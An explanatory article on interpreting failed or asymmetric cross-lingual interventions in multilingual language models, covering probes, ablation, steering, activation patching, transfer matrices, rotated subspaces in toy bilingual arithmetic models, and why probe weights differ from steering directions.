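# Presence without use: interpreting failed or asymmetric cross-lingual interventions

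## Decodable information, used information and how interventions test for use

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with one set of weights. It may handle a grammatical concept such as number (singular or plural) with the same internal mechanism in every language, or it may have separate mechanisms for some languages. Researchers study this in two ways. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output. They also intervene by changing the activations while the model runs and observing the effect on the output.

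A concept is present in a model if a classifier can decode it from the activations. The model uses the concept if its output depends on that encoding when it runs normally. Presence is easier to establish than use, and the results become hard to interpret when a probe works in two languages but an intervention works in only one.

In a constructed example, a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with *are*, and continues the Hindi for "the boys" with the plural *jāte haiṃ* ("go") rather than the singular *jātā hai*. At layer 12, a probe trained on English sentences to detect grammatical number labels 95% of English subjects correctly and, with no further training, 91% of Hindi ones. A researcher then shifts the layer-12 activations along the probe's direction, from plural towards singular. The English verb switches to the singular in 80 of 100 sentences, but the Hindi verb switches in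 only 3 of 100.

Real data are messier than this constructed case. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes on the small multilingual model XGLM-1.7B to tell correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement in seventeen languages. The Hindi probe scored 0.375 on Hindi itself, which is worse than chance. Interventions also often transfer between languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found consistent transfer in four models for number agreement and two other constructions, though Hindi was not among their fifteen languages. The failure in the constructed case therefore usually appears in a weaker form in practice.

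### The residual stream and the probe

A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $f_\ell$ also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens. The running sum is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A later layer can pick up a feature only through the directions in which an earlier layer put it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces such channels and finds that they are narrow: in GPT-2, one of them is a three-dimensional subspace of the stream. A vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates has plenty of room for directions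 that hold information and that no later layer picks up.

A linear probe takes the vector $h$ and predicts a label from $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$. With two labels, this reduces to one direction $w$ and a threshold, and the probe predicts "plural" when $w^\top h + b > 0$. Many researchers skip the classifier and use the difference of means, the average activation for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones, as the direction.

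A transferred probe applies the $w$ and $b$ learned in the source language (English, say) unchanged to the target language (Hindi), while a refitted probe learns new parameters from Hindi data. The two can disagree simply because Hindi values are shifted along $w$. Suppose English singulars sit near 0 along $w$ and English plurals near 2, so that the probe puts its threshold at 1. If Hindi singulars sit near 3 and Hindi plurals near 5, the transferred probe labels every Hindi subject plural and scores 50%, while a refitted probe with the same direction and a threshold of 4 makes no mistakes. An accurate refitted probe therefore shows that number is present in Hindi. An accurate transferred probe also shows that Hindi number runs along the English direction, with roughly the English threshold. Neither result shows whether later layers depend on that direction.

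### How decoding and use came apart

The first worry about probes was that a high-scoring probe might have learned the task from its training labels rather than found structure in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to distinguish these cases. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge does not help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

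On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second probe's low selectivity makes its score weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but clearly higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

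*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a problem with using selectivity to compare probes. The paper's probing method added very little of its own by other measures, yet it scored 74.48% on a control task for part of speech, and selectivity would have ranked it last among the probes compared. The assumption that activations cannot hold the answers to a random task seems doubtful, because the random tag depends only on the word, so any activation that identifies the word also indirectly contains the tag. With that qualification, control tasks remain a useful check on a probe's capacity to memorise, but even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

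Testing whether a model uses information requires removing it and checking whether the model performs worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a masked language model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no new classifier beat always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the cleaned activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

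Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information from BERT reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Some of this drop was due to the number of directions removed, 585 of 768, since removing 585 random directions reduced accuracy to 56.47%. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer, so BERT's representations contained this information too. But after Elazar and colleagues removed it (36 directions), word-prediction accuracy was 94.21%, compared with 94.00% before. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage caused by removal, although six points are too few to reliably detect a modest correlation.

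Elazar and colleagues interpreted the phrase-boundary result cautiously. They had removed the information just before the word-prediction step, and BERT might have already used it in an earlier layer. When they repeated the test on masked words, the condition BERT trains under, removal slightly lowered prediction accuracy, from 57.71% to 56.89%. The original finding that phrase boundaries were not used therefore applies only to BERT's final representations of unmasked words.

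The same distinction appeared a little later in multilingual work. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) objected in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* that most multilingual probing was only correlational. They set individual neurons to the values they would have had if the subject were plural instead of singular, then measured the change in the ratio of plural to singular verb probability. In a 564-million-parameter version of XGLM, the neurons with the largest effects overlapped across languages, but in multilingual BERT they mostly did not. The study covered only English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, partly because the method requires verbs that are a single token.

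### Four ways to change an activation

Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token while the model processes a base input. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be a few orthonormal directions. Then $UU^\top h$ is the projection of $h$ onto the subspace they span.

Projection ablation removes that part:

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Removing the single direction $(1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) uses a common variant that subtracts the average activation before projecting, so the coordinate ends up at its average value instead of zero. If the model then does worse at its task, the usual conclusion is that it needed the direction, and if its performance doesn't change, that it did not.

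*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why neither conclusion is safe. Suppose the activation holds a binary value twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to rely on the first coordinate. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the ablated activations decodes $y$ from the second coordinate just as well. The model's accuracy collapses if the next layer reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second, but the ablation hasn't removed $y$ in either case. In small sequence models on artificial tasks, Jiang found the same recovery in every case examined. In one, the probe scored 0.987 before the ablation and a new probe scored 0.988 after it. When Jiang instead removed directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, while removing random subspaces of equal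 size reduced it by less than 0.03. One of the two models had lost 0.02% when only the probe's own direction was removed.

Projection ablation can also produce a null result because it was applied at the wrong layer. Srivastav ablated the direction that separates Chinese from English output in Qwen 3.5-2B. Ablation in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its baseline of 0.890, while ablation at layer 24, the last, reduced it to 0.176. The experiment tested output language rather than a grammatical concept, but the same caution about layer choice applies to grammatical concepts.

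Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is a concept direction, perhaps a difference of means or a probe's $w$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Srivastav scales $\alpha$ by the typical distance between the two classes in real activations, which is a sensible unit. Steering tests whether a push along $d$ is enough to move the output, not whether the model normally depends on $d$. A push can succeed through a dormant pathway, a route that real input never activates. When steering fails, the push may have been too weak, other evidence for the plural may have been too strong for a moderate push to overturn, or the layers above may not respond to $d$ when the text is Hindi. A random direction of the same length gives a baseline. In Srivastav's English-to-Chinese test at layer 18, the real direction produced a Chinese share of 0.994 and random ones 0.027.

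Whole-state patching involves no direction at all. The model processes a second input, the donor, and the researcher copies its entire activation at the chosen site into the base run:

$$h' = h_{\text{donor}}$$

(The literature usually calls the donor the "source", which is easy to confuse with the source language.) *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, because the prompts are otherwise identical. Copying them from the Italian for "The Colosseum is in" shows where the model keeps the language of the prompt. In cross-lingual work, a Hindi donor and an English base may differ in number but always differ in language, so an effect or its absence may have little to do with number.

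*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, gives the usual reading of a patch that changes nothing, which is that the information was "encoded elsewhere". Heimersheim and Nanda describe another possibility. If the output needs both component A and component B, patching the right value into A alone does nothing because B still holds the wrong one, so A looks irrelevant even though the model needs it. If either component suffices, the opposite test can mislead, because patching a wrong value into A during a successful run does nothing while B still holds the right one. The effect of a patch also depends on its position. Boguraev and colleagues found that the places where an intervention had an effect moved from the subject in early layers to the last token in late ones. A patch at the subject noun in a late layer should therefore do nothing, and that result would not be a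 finding about grammar.

The fourth method swaps only part of the activation. In an interchange intervention on a subspace, the base run keeps everything outside $U$ and takes the donor's values inside it:

$$h' = h + UU^\top (h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

If $U$ spans the whole space, this intervention is whole-state patching, and if a zero vector replaces the donor, it is projection ablation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns $U$ by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The training goal comes from a hypothesis about what the model computes. For example, if the model computes the subject's number and then uses it to pick the verb, swapping the number from "the key" into "the keys" should change *are* to *is*. DAS searches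 for a $U$ that produces this change. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

Geiger and colleagues motivate the search with a tiny network which computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Its hidden units are a rotation of the inputs by 20 degrees,

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Let the base be $(0,1)$ and the donor $(1,1)$. Copying the donor's first input should give $(1,1)$ and so "true". But if the researcher copies the hidden unit $h_1$, the sum is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$ and the answer is still "false". Nothing changed, and the obvious conclusion, that the network keeps no separate record of its first input, is wrong. Rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, rotate forward again, and the sum is 1.88. The answer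 flips. The record was there all along in a different basis.

A null result from DAS can mean that the search looked at the wrong site, allowed too few dimensions or stopped too early. If the subspace was learned from English and tested on Hindi, $U$ may also fit only English. A positive result can overstate the effect, because the search optimises for it.

### Transfer matrices

Comparisons between languages are usually reported in a transfer matrix. Boguraev and colleagues define an entry $M_{ij}$ as the effect of an intervention trained on language $i$ and tested on language $j$, so rows are source languages and columns are target languages. In the constructed example below, each entry is the share of sentences where the verb switched number.

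| Source ↓ / target → | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Transfer is weak when $M_{ij}$ is far below $M_{jj}$, the effect of the target language's own direction. It is asymmetric when $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ differ by more than noise. Transfer from English to Hindi is both weak and asymmetric, since its effect is 0.03, compared with 0.70 for Hindi's own direction and 0.45 for transfer from Hindi to English. If Hindi's own direction had achieved only 0.02, the 0.03 would not be evidence of weak transfer, because no direction would have worked on Hindi.

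Rahbar's experiment originally covered 272 ordered pairs of different languages. A null result would have been weak evidence without the pairs of each language with itself, which Rahbar later added. Steering a language along its own direction strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 6.21 nats (units of log-probability) more than a random direction did. The gain from another language's direction was 2.85 nats, a little under half. This is weak transfer by the definition above, though the experiment used one small model and averaged scores over many languages.

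The scaling of the entries also matters. Boguraev and colleagues divide by the source language's own score, which gives the fraction of a direction's effect in the source language that carries over to the target. Dividing by the target's own score gives the fraction of the effect achievable in the target. For Hindi to English in the table, the two values are close, at 0.64 and 0.56, but they differ greatly when one diagonal entry is small.

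*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) correlates activation-patching results between languages that conjugate their verbs. The average correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, depending on which two verb forms the patch exchanged and in which direction. These correlations support the view that two languages depend on the same parts of the network, but they do not test transfer, so they do not show that an activation-space direction from one language would have any effect in the other.

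### Three claims that a null result may support

Suppose an intervention using the English number direction fails in Hindi. Someone may claim that the model does not use number in Hindi, that it does not use this subspace in Hindi, or only that this intervention did not change the Hindi output. It is surprisingly easy to treat the last claim as if it established the first.

Jiang's two-coordinate activation illustrates the difference. Let $y = 1$ for plural and $y = -1$ for singular in both languages, with activation $h = (y, y)$. The English verb depends on the first coordinate and the Hindi verb on the second. A probe on the first coordinate transfers perfectly from English to Hindi. Steering a plural sentence by $-2$ along that coordinate gives $(-1, 1)$, which makes the English verb singular but leaves the Hindi verb plural. The model does not use the first coordinate in Hindi, but it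 does use number there, through the second coordinate.

If the Hindi rule instead makes the verb plural when $x_1 + 3x_2$ is positive, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two coordinates, the same push lowers the score from 4 to 2. The verb stays plural, so an experiment that counts switched verbs records a zero. But the model now does use the first coordinate in Hindi, and measuring the margin between the two verb forms would detect this.

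For agreement, the claim that the model does not use number at all in the target language is usually the least plausible one, even before any intervention. A model that picks the right Hindi verb for subjects it has never met must use number in some form, unless it relies on memorised word sequences. Phrase boundaries in BERT are a better candidate for real non-use, since a model can perhaps predict most words without them, but even there Elazar and colleagues limited their conclusion to one part of the model. Most cross-lingual studies aim to establish the claim about the subspace. To support that claim with a null result, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that the intervention missed something the model does use, which takes further tests, such as checking the diagonal of the transfer matrix.

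The candidate explanations for the Hindi failure are these:

- English and Hindi may share a subspace for number and yet point in different directions inside it, as happened with numerals in the toy bilingual model of Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, where the average cosine between corresponding answers was 0.015.
- Hindi may have a pathway of its own to the verb, which bypasses the shared subspace or makes up for damage to it.
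- The supposed number direction may contain a component of "this is English", so that adding it to a Hindi sentence changes more than number.
- The intervention may produce an off-distribution activation, one that no real sentence would produce, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that such activations can switch on hidden pathways and mislead in either direction.
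- The probe, the baseline or the score may simply be worse in Hindi than in English, in which case part of the gap between the languages is measurement error.
- Transfer may fail in one direction only because of how the two languages differ, for instance when one of them marks on the verb a distinction that the other leaves unmarked.

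## A shared subspace whose directions differ between languages

A model can encode a concept in the same few dimensions for two languages but along different directions. Suppose a model encodes grammatical number in the first two coordinates of its activations. In language A, plural subjects are at (1, 0) and singular ones at (−1, 0). In language B, plural subjects are at (0, 1) and singular ones at (0, −1). The later layers choose the verb form in A by the sign of the first coordinate and in B by the sign of the second.

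Projection ablation of the plane sends every subject to (0, 0) and removes the number distinction in both languages, so both use the plane. Steering a plural subject in B towards the singular with A's direction adds (−2, 0), which gives (−2, 1). B's verb stays plural because the second coordinate is still positive, although the same push in A turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and switches the verb. A probe transferred from A can't distinguish singular from plural in B either, because every subject in B has a first coordinate of zero, while a refitted probe makes no mistakes.

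An interchange intervention on the plane fails in a more confusing way. If a researcher copies the plane's coordinates from a plural sentence in A into a singular sentence in B, (1, 0) replaces (0, −1). The coordinate that B's verb depends on moves from −1 to 0, halfway to its plural value. This removes the singular signal without adding the plural one, and a researcher measuring the margin between the two verb forms could easily mistake the change for weak transfer.

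The repair is to rotate the donor's values before inserting them:

$$h' = h + U\left(R\,U^\top h_{\text{donor}} - U^\top h\right), \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The quarter turn $R$ maps A's plural (1, 0) onto B's plural (0, 1), and the swap now works. This proves very little for a concept with only two values, because some rotation always maps one line onto another, so the repaired swap amounts to steering B with its own direction. The test becomes informative when the concept has many values, because a researcher can fit the rotation on some of them and check it on the rest.

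How the plane was estimated also matters. With two classes, the difference of means is a single line, which for A in this example is the horizontal axis. Ablating that line in B removes none of the difference between B's classes. A researcher finds the plane only by pooling both languages, and a pooled subspace contains both directions by construction, whether or not the languages share anything. Ablation is good evidence of sharing when the subspace was estimated from one language alone and removing it damages performance in the other.

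### Partial rotations

For angles smaller than a quarter turn, suppose the class means still lie at distance 1 from the origin and individual sentences scatter around them equally in all directions. The table gives the accuracy of A's probe in B and the share of B's plural sentences whose verb turns singular after the push of length 2 along A's direction. The scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the "noisy" case and 0.2 in the "clean" case.

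| Angle between A's and B's directions | Transferred probe, noisy | Verbs switched, noisy | Transferred probe, clean | Verbs switched, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 45° | 92% | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| 60° | 84% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 75° | 70% | 17% | 90% | 1% |
| 90° | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0% |

The probe only has to get the sign right, so it can still work at a large angle when the classes are cleanly separated. The intervention has to move the activation far enough, and its push in B shrinks with the cosine of the angle. At 75 degrees with cleanly separated classes, the probe transfers with 90% accuracy, but the intervention almost never works. This is close to the puzzling pattern in the constructed English and Hindi example.

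However, rotation alone would not explain the example if the Hindi classes overlap as much as the English ones. The English probe scored only 95% on English, so the English classes overlap somewhat. With the same overlap in Hindi, a drop from 95% to 91% corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between the two languages' directions. A push strong enough to switch 80% of English verbs should then switch about 65% of Hindi verbs, far more than the 3% in the example. The accuracy of each language's own probe therefore matters for the diagnosis. When classes overlap a good deal, a probe that transfers well makes a large rotation unlikely.

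### Two languages that describe the same arithmetic

Riemenschneider and Frank trained toy bilingual models in which they controlled everything the two languages had in common. Each model has one layer, four attention heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Both languages describe arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap round after 112, so 60 + 70 = 17. Each language has its own input and output tokens for the 113 numbers and its own prefix for each task, so nothing in the vocabulary links one language's "seven" with the other's. The models train on 30% of the operand pairs, the same pairs in both languages. The analysis covers 20 models per condition, each at least 98% accurate on unseen pairs.

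Each language has an average vector for every answer from 0 to 112, which is the mean of the final residual-stream vectors at the equals sign over all problems with that answer, minus the language's overall mean. The cosine between the two languages' averages for the same answer measures how closely their directions match. A language's answer subspace is spanned by the eight directions along which its 113 averages vary most, and the overlap between the two subspaces is the mean cosine of the angles between them. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and random eight-dimensional subspaces of this space have an overlap of 0.211.

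With addition as the only task, the overlap was 0.944. Ablating one language's answer subspace while the model worked in the other reduced accuracy by 0.989, nearly as much as the positive control of ablating the working language's own subspace (0.992). Ablating a random subspace of the same size, or the answer subspace of a separately trained model, reduced accuracy by 0.001, so the damage depends on the particular coordinates that the two languages share inside one model. Yet the average cosine between matching answers in the two languages was 0.015. When Riemenschneider and Frank ran a problem in one language and allowed only the other language's number tokens as output, the top-scoring token was correct 1.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance.

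The amount of sharing measured depends on the size of the subspace. With two directions instead of eight, the overlap in these models was 0.577 and the accuracy loss was 0.564. Results for the two sizes are not strictly comparable, because larger subspaces remove more regardless of how much the languages share. Still, examining only the top one or two directions would have underestimated the sharing.

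### Why maximum aligns every number and subtraction only zero

Addition leaves the numbers unaligned because correct addition does not determine which number a token stands for. Suppose every operand in one language secretly means the number 5 higher, and every answer the number 10 higher. The equation 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 8 + 9 = 17, which is still true, and so is every other equation. Multiplying all numbers by a constant also preserves addition. In general, operands can change to $kx + \delta$ as long as answers change to $kx + 2\delta$, because

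$$(ka + \delta) + (kb + \delta) = k(a + b) + 2\delta.$$

With 112 possible values of $k$ and 113 of $\delta$, there are 12,656 such relabelings, including the identity. Each answer is moved by at least one of them. A model trained on addition can therefore add perfectly in both languages while assigning numbers to directions in unrelated ways in each.

Subtraction cancels the shift, since $(ka + \delta) - (kb + \delta) = k(a - b)$. Zero times any $k$ is still zero, so an answer of 0 stays the same under every relabeling, while scaling by $k$ can change other answers. If $k = 2$, then 9 − 4 = 5 becomes 18 − 8 = 10, but the answer to 9 − 9 is still 0.

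The maximum of two numbers depends on their order, so a relabeling preserves the maximum only if it preserves the order of all 113 numbers. The only relabeling that does so leaves every number unchanged. With $k = 2$ again, doubling modulo 113 sends 60 to 7 and 50 to 100. Since max(60, 50) = 60, the maximum of 7 and 100 would have to be 7, but it is 100.

The trained models followed this analysis closely. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a linear classifier in one language to detect the answer 0, or the answer 1, and then applied it unchanged in the other language. The last two columns below give its accuracy in the other language, where chance is 0.5.

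| Training tasks | Relabelings allowed | Subspace overlap | Cosine for answer 0 | Cosine for other answers | Transferred classifier, answer 0 | Transferred classifier, answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | 0.944 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Addition, two copies | 12,656 | 0.928 | −0.083 | 0.003 | 0.493 | 0.518 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0.889 | 0.907 | −0.016 | 0.843 | 0.502 |
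| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.032 | 0.857 | 0.505 |
| Addition and maximum | 1 | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.735 |

The overlap is high in every row, while the cosines and classifier results vary together. The amount of training does not explain the differences, since extra training on addition had no effect. The number of relabelings does not explain them either, since subtraction alone allows as many as addition and still aligns the answer zero. An answer aligns when every relabeling leaves it in place. The classifier results come from frozen transformers, so the classifiers are transferred probes in the strict sense. Fine-tuning the whole model in one language gave the same pattern, with values of 0.778 and 0.772 for the models that also learned the maximum.

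Riemenschneider and Frank also tested the explanation by changing the architecture but not the task. In the standard models, a number has separate parameters as an operand and as an answer, so the two roles can shift by different amounts. Tying these parameters within each language forces $kx + \delta$ to equal $kx + 2\delta$, so $\delta$ must be 0 and the answer zero maps to zero. They trained 20 tied models on addition alone. Problems whose answer is zero usually produced the other language's zero in 35 of 40 language directions, compared with 1 of 40 in the standard models. This is strong confirmation because tying adds no information about how the two languages correspond.

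The alignment can also hold in only one direction. Of the 20 models that learned only subtraction, 11 matched zero to zero in both directions and nine in just one. Where the match failed, the model generally kept choosing the same wrong number. Which language a model mastered the task in first did not explain which direction worked, since that language was the source in five of the nine cases and the target in four.

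Riemenschneider and Frank removed subspaces, read answers out through the other language's tokens and transferred classifiers, but they did not copy one language's answer coordinates into a run in the other. Such a swap would presumably produce the wrong number in the models trained on addition. This inference is fairly safe at the final residual stream, because only the output layer follows and the swap is almost the same operation as reading one language's state through the other's tokens. It is less certain for a swap before the model's last computation.

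Even in the models that learned the maximum, where matching answers had a cosine of 0.843, reading answers across languages succeeded only 12.5% of the time. This is probably partly because a correct readout has to score higher than 112 other numbers, whereas the classifier makes a single yes-or-no decision. The readout also includes each language's mean activation, which the cosines leave out. A high cosine is therefore a reason to expect some transfer, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much.

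### Whether real languages are rotated against each other

Natural languages give a model far more clues for alignment than modular addition does. Riemenschneider and Frank name shared tokens, parallel passages and text that mixes languages, and they expect rare entities and languages with little training data to align less reliably. Without such clues, a model could swap singular and plural throughout its representation of one language and every subject would still match its verb, so agreement alone cannot determine which value is singular and which is plural. Words such as "two" and "many" can, if the model has already aligned them across languages. Applying Riemenschneider and Frank's argument to grammatical number is an extension that nobody has tested.

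In real models, different languages' sentiment directions look nearly the same. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares each language's steering direction with a multilingual one in three model families. The cosines range from 0.982 to 0.997 in Gemma-3. They are 0.985 for Chinese and 0.937 for Javanese in Qwen-3, and 0.970 for Javanese in Llama-3.2. Judging from these layer averages, the Chinese and Javanese directions in Qwen-3 are at most about 30 degrees apart, so steering along one would still act mostly along the other. Boguraev and colleagues found consistent transfer for number agreement, which also suggests that large rotations are not the normal case. A rotated code seems best treated as a possibility to check for a particular concept and language, especially a language with little training data.

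When the directions differ between languages, they may differ only by a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examines models that each learned a single language, so there was no reason for their coordinates to agree. Without a mapping, matching one model's representation to its counterpart in another succeeded 0.2% of the time. After a single fitted rotation, it succeeded 88.7% of the time, on average over 72 ordered language pairs. The relative positions of the representations were already similar, but the axes differed.

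Rotations can also transfer interventions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to move steering directions for 300 unseen words from one language model to another of a different family. Steering towards "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor", and at middle depth the pattern of such side effects from the transferred directions correlated at 0.78 with the pattern from the receiving model's own directions. Both results concern separate models, whereas the languages inside one multilingual model share weights from the start. Still, they suggest that a researcher who finds overlapping subspaces and failed swaps should fit a rotation before concluding that the target language does not use the subspace.

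### Why a probe's weights can point the wrong way

Two probes can also have nearly perpendicular weights when the concept has exactly the same direction in both languages, because a probe's weights depend on the noise as well as the concept.

Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu_1$ for plurals and $\mu_0$ for singulars, and that both classes scatter with the same covariance $\Sigma$, called the within-class covariance. With equally many singulars and plurals, the best classifier compares how probable the activation is under each class:

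$$\log\frac{p(h \mid \text{plural})}{p(h \mid \text{singular})} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

Multiplying this out produces the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ twice with opposite signs. It cancels, and what remains is linear in $h$:

$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

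where $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference of means. A logistic-regression probe approaches the same direction when it has enough data. The inverse covariance makes the probe discount directions in which sentences of the same class vary a lot, and it also lets the probe use one coordinate to cancel noise in another.

Let the difference of means be (1, 0) in both languages, so that only the first coordinate carries number. Both coordinates have unit variance, and their noise has a correlation of +0.9 in A and −0.9 in B. Then

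$$\Sigma_A^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_A \propto (1, -0.9), \qquad w_B \propto (1, 0.9).$$

The cosine between the two probes is $(1 - 0.81)/(1 + 0.81) = 0.105$. In A, the second coordinate is a good estimate of the noise in the first, so A's probe subtracts it. Along $w_A$ the classes are 1 unit apart and the variance is $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$, so the classes are 2.29 standard deviations apart and the accuracy is about 87%. In B the noise has the opposite sign, so the subtraction adds noise. The variance rises to 3.43, the separation falls to 0.54 standard deviations, and A's probe scores about 61%. The difference of means, used as a probe, gets 69% in both languages, which is worse than A's probe in A but better in B.

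Steering has the same problem if the model's later layers are tuned to each language's noise, so that they read number along $w_A$ in A and $w_B$ in B. In that case, a push along A's probe has only 0.105 of the effect in B of an equally long push along B's own probe. An equally long push along the difference of means has 0.74 of the best possible effect in both languages. If the later layers instead read only the first coordinate, A's probe steers A and B equally well. Probe weights alone are not enough to tell which case applies to a given model.

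The cosine between two languages' probes can therefore be near zero whether their codes are rotated or identical. The differences of means distinguish these cases, since their cosine is 0 in the rotated example and 1 here. When only a probe is available, multiplying its weights by the covariance of the activations recovers the direction in which the classes differ. In this example, $\Sigma_A w_A$ and $\Sigma_B w_B$ both point along (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues made this argument for brain imaging in 2014. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies it to neural networks, using "filter" for the best direction for reading a concept and "pattern" for the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

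A probe's weights and its pattern can differ greatly in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes, covering 25 tasks in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, while the pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also changed more than the difference of means when the training questions changed. Among five versions of the same probe, the two least similar had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Part of the distance between an English probe and a Hindi probe may therefore be estimation noise rather than a difference between the languages.

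### Probing and steering within one language

Whether the best probe is a worse direction for steering is an empirical matter. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested it in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They constructed a family of directions between the noise-adjusted probe and the difference of means:

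$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives nearly the full correction for noise, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. Steering further along a direction changes all predictions more, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same amount.

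Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where a random positive example scored above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time. With the difference of means, this fell to 60 to 89%. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the difference of means. The best $\lambda$ was larger for steering than for probing in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference of means did not steer at all.

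For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did. Geometry explains most of this gap. If only the part of the push along the difference of means matters, the steering effect should be proportional to the cosine between the two, and this prediction correlated at 0.91 or above with the measured curve in all six cases. The most striking example was Gemma, whose difference of means was a very poor probe for truthfulness, at 59.6%, but still steered the model.

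The difference of means did not always steer best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly, but this advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third once the probe read the same texts that were being steered. For truthfulness in Gemma, the same change of texts made the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steer 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means had become weak. The more stable result is that the best direction for reading differs from the best direction for steering. If steering with a probe's weights fails in a cross-lingual experiment, the experiment should be repeated with the difference of means, and probably with an intermediate direction too.

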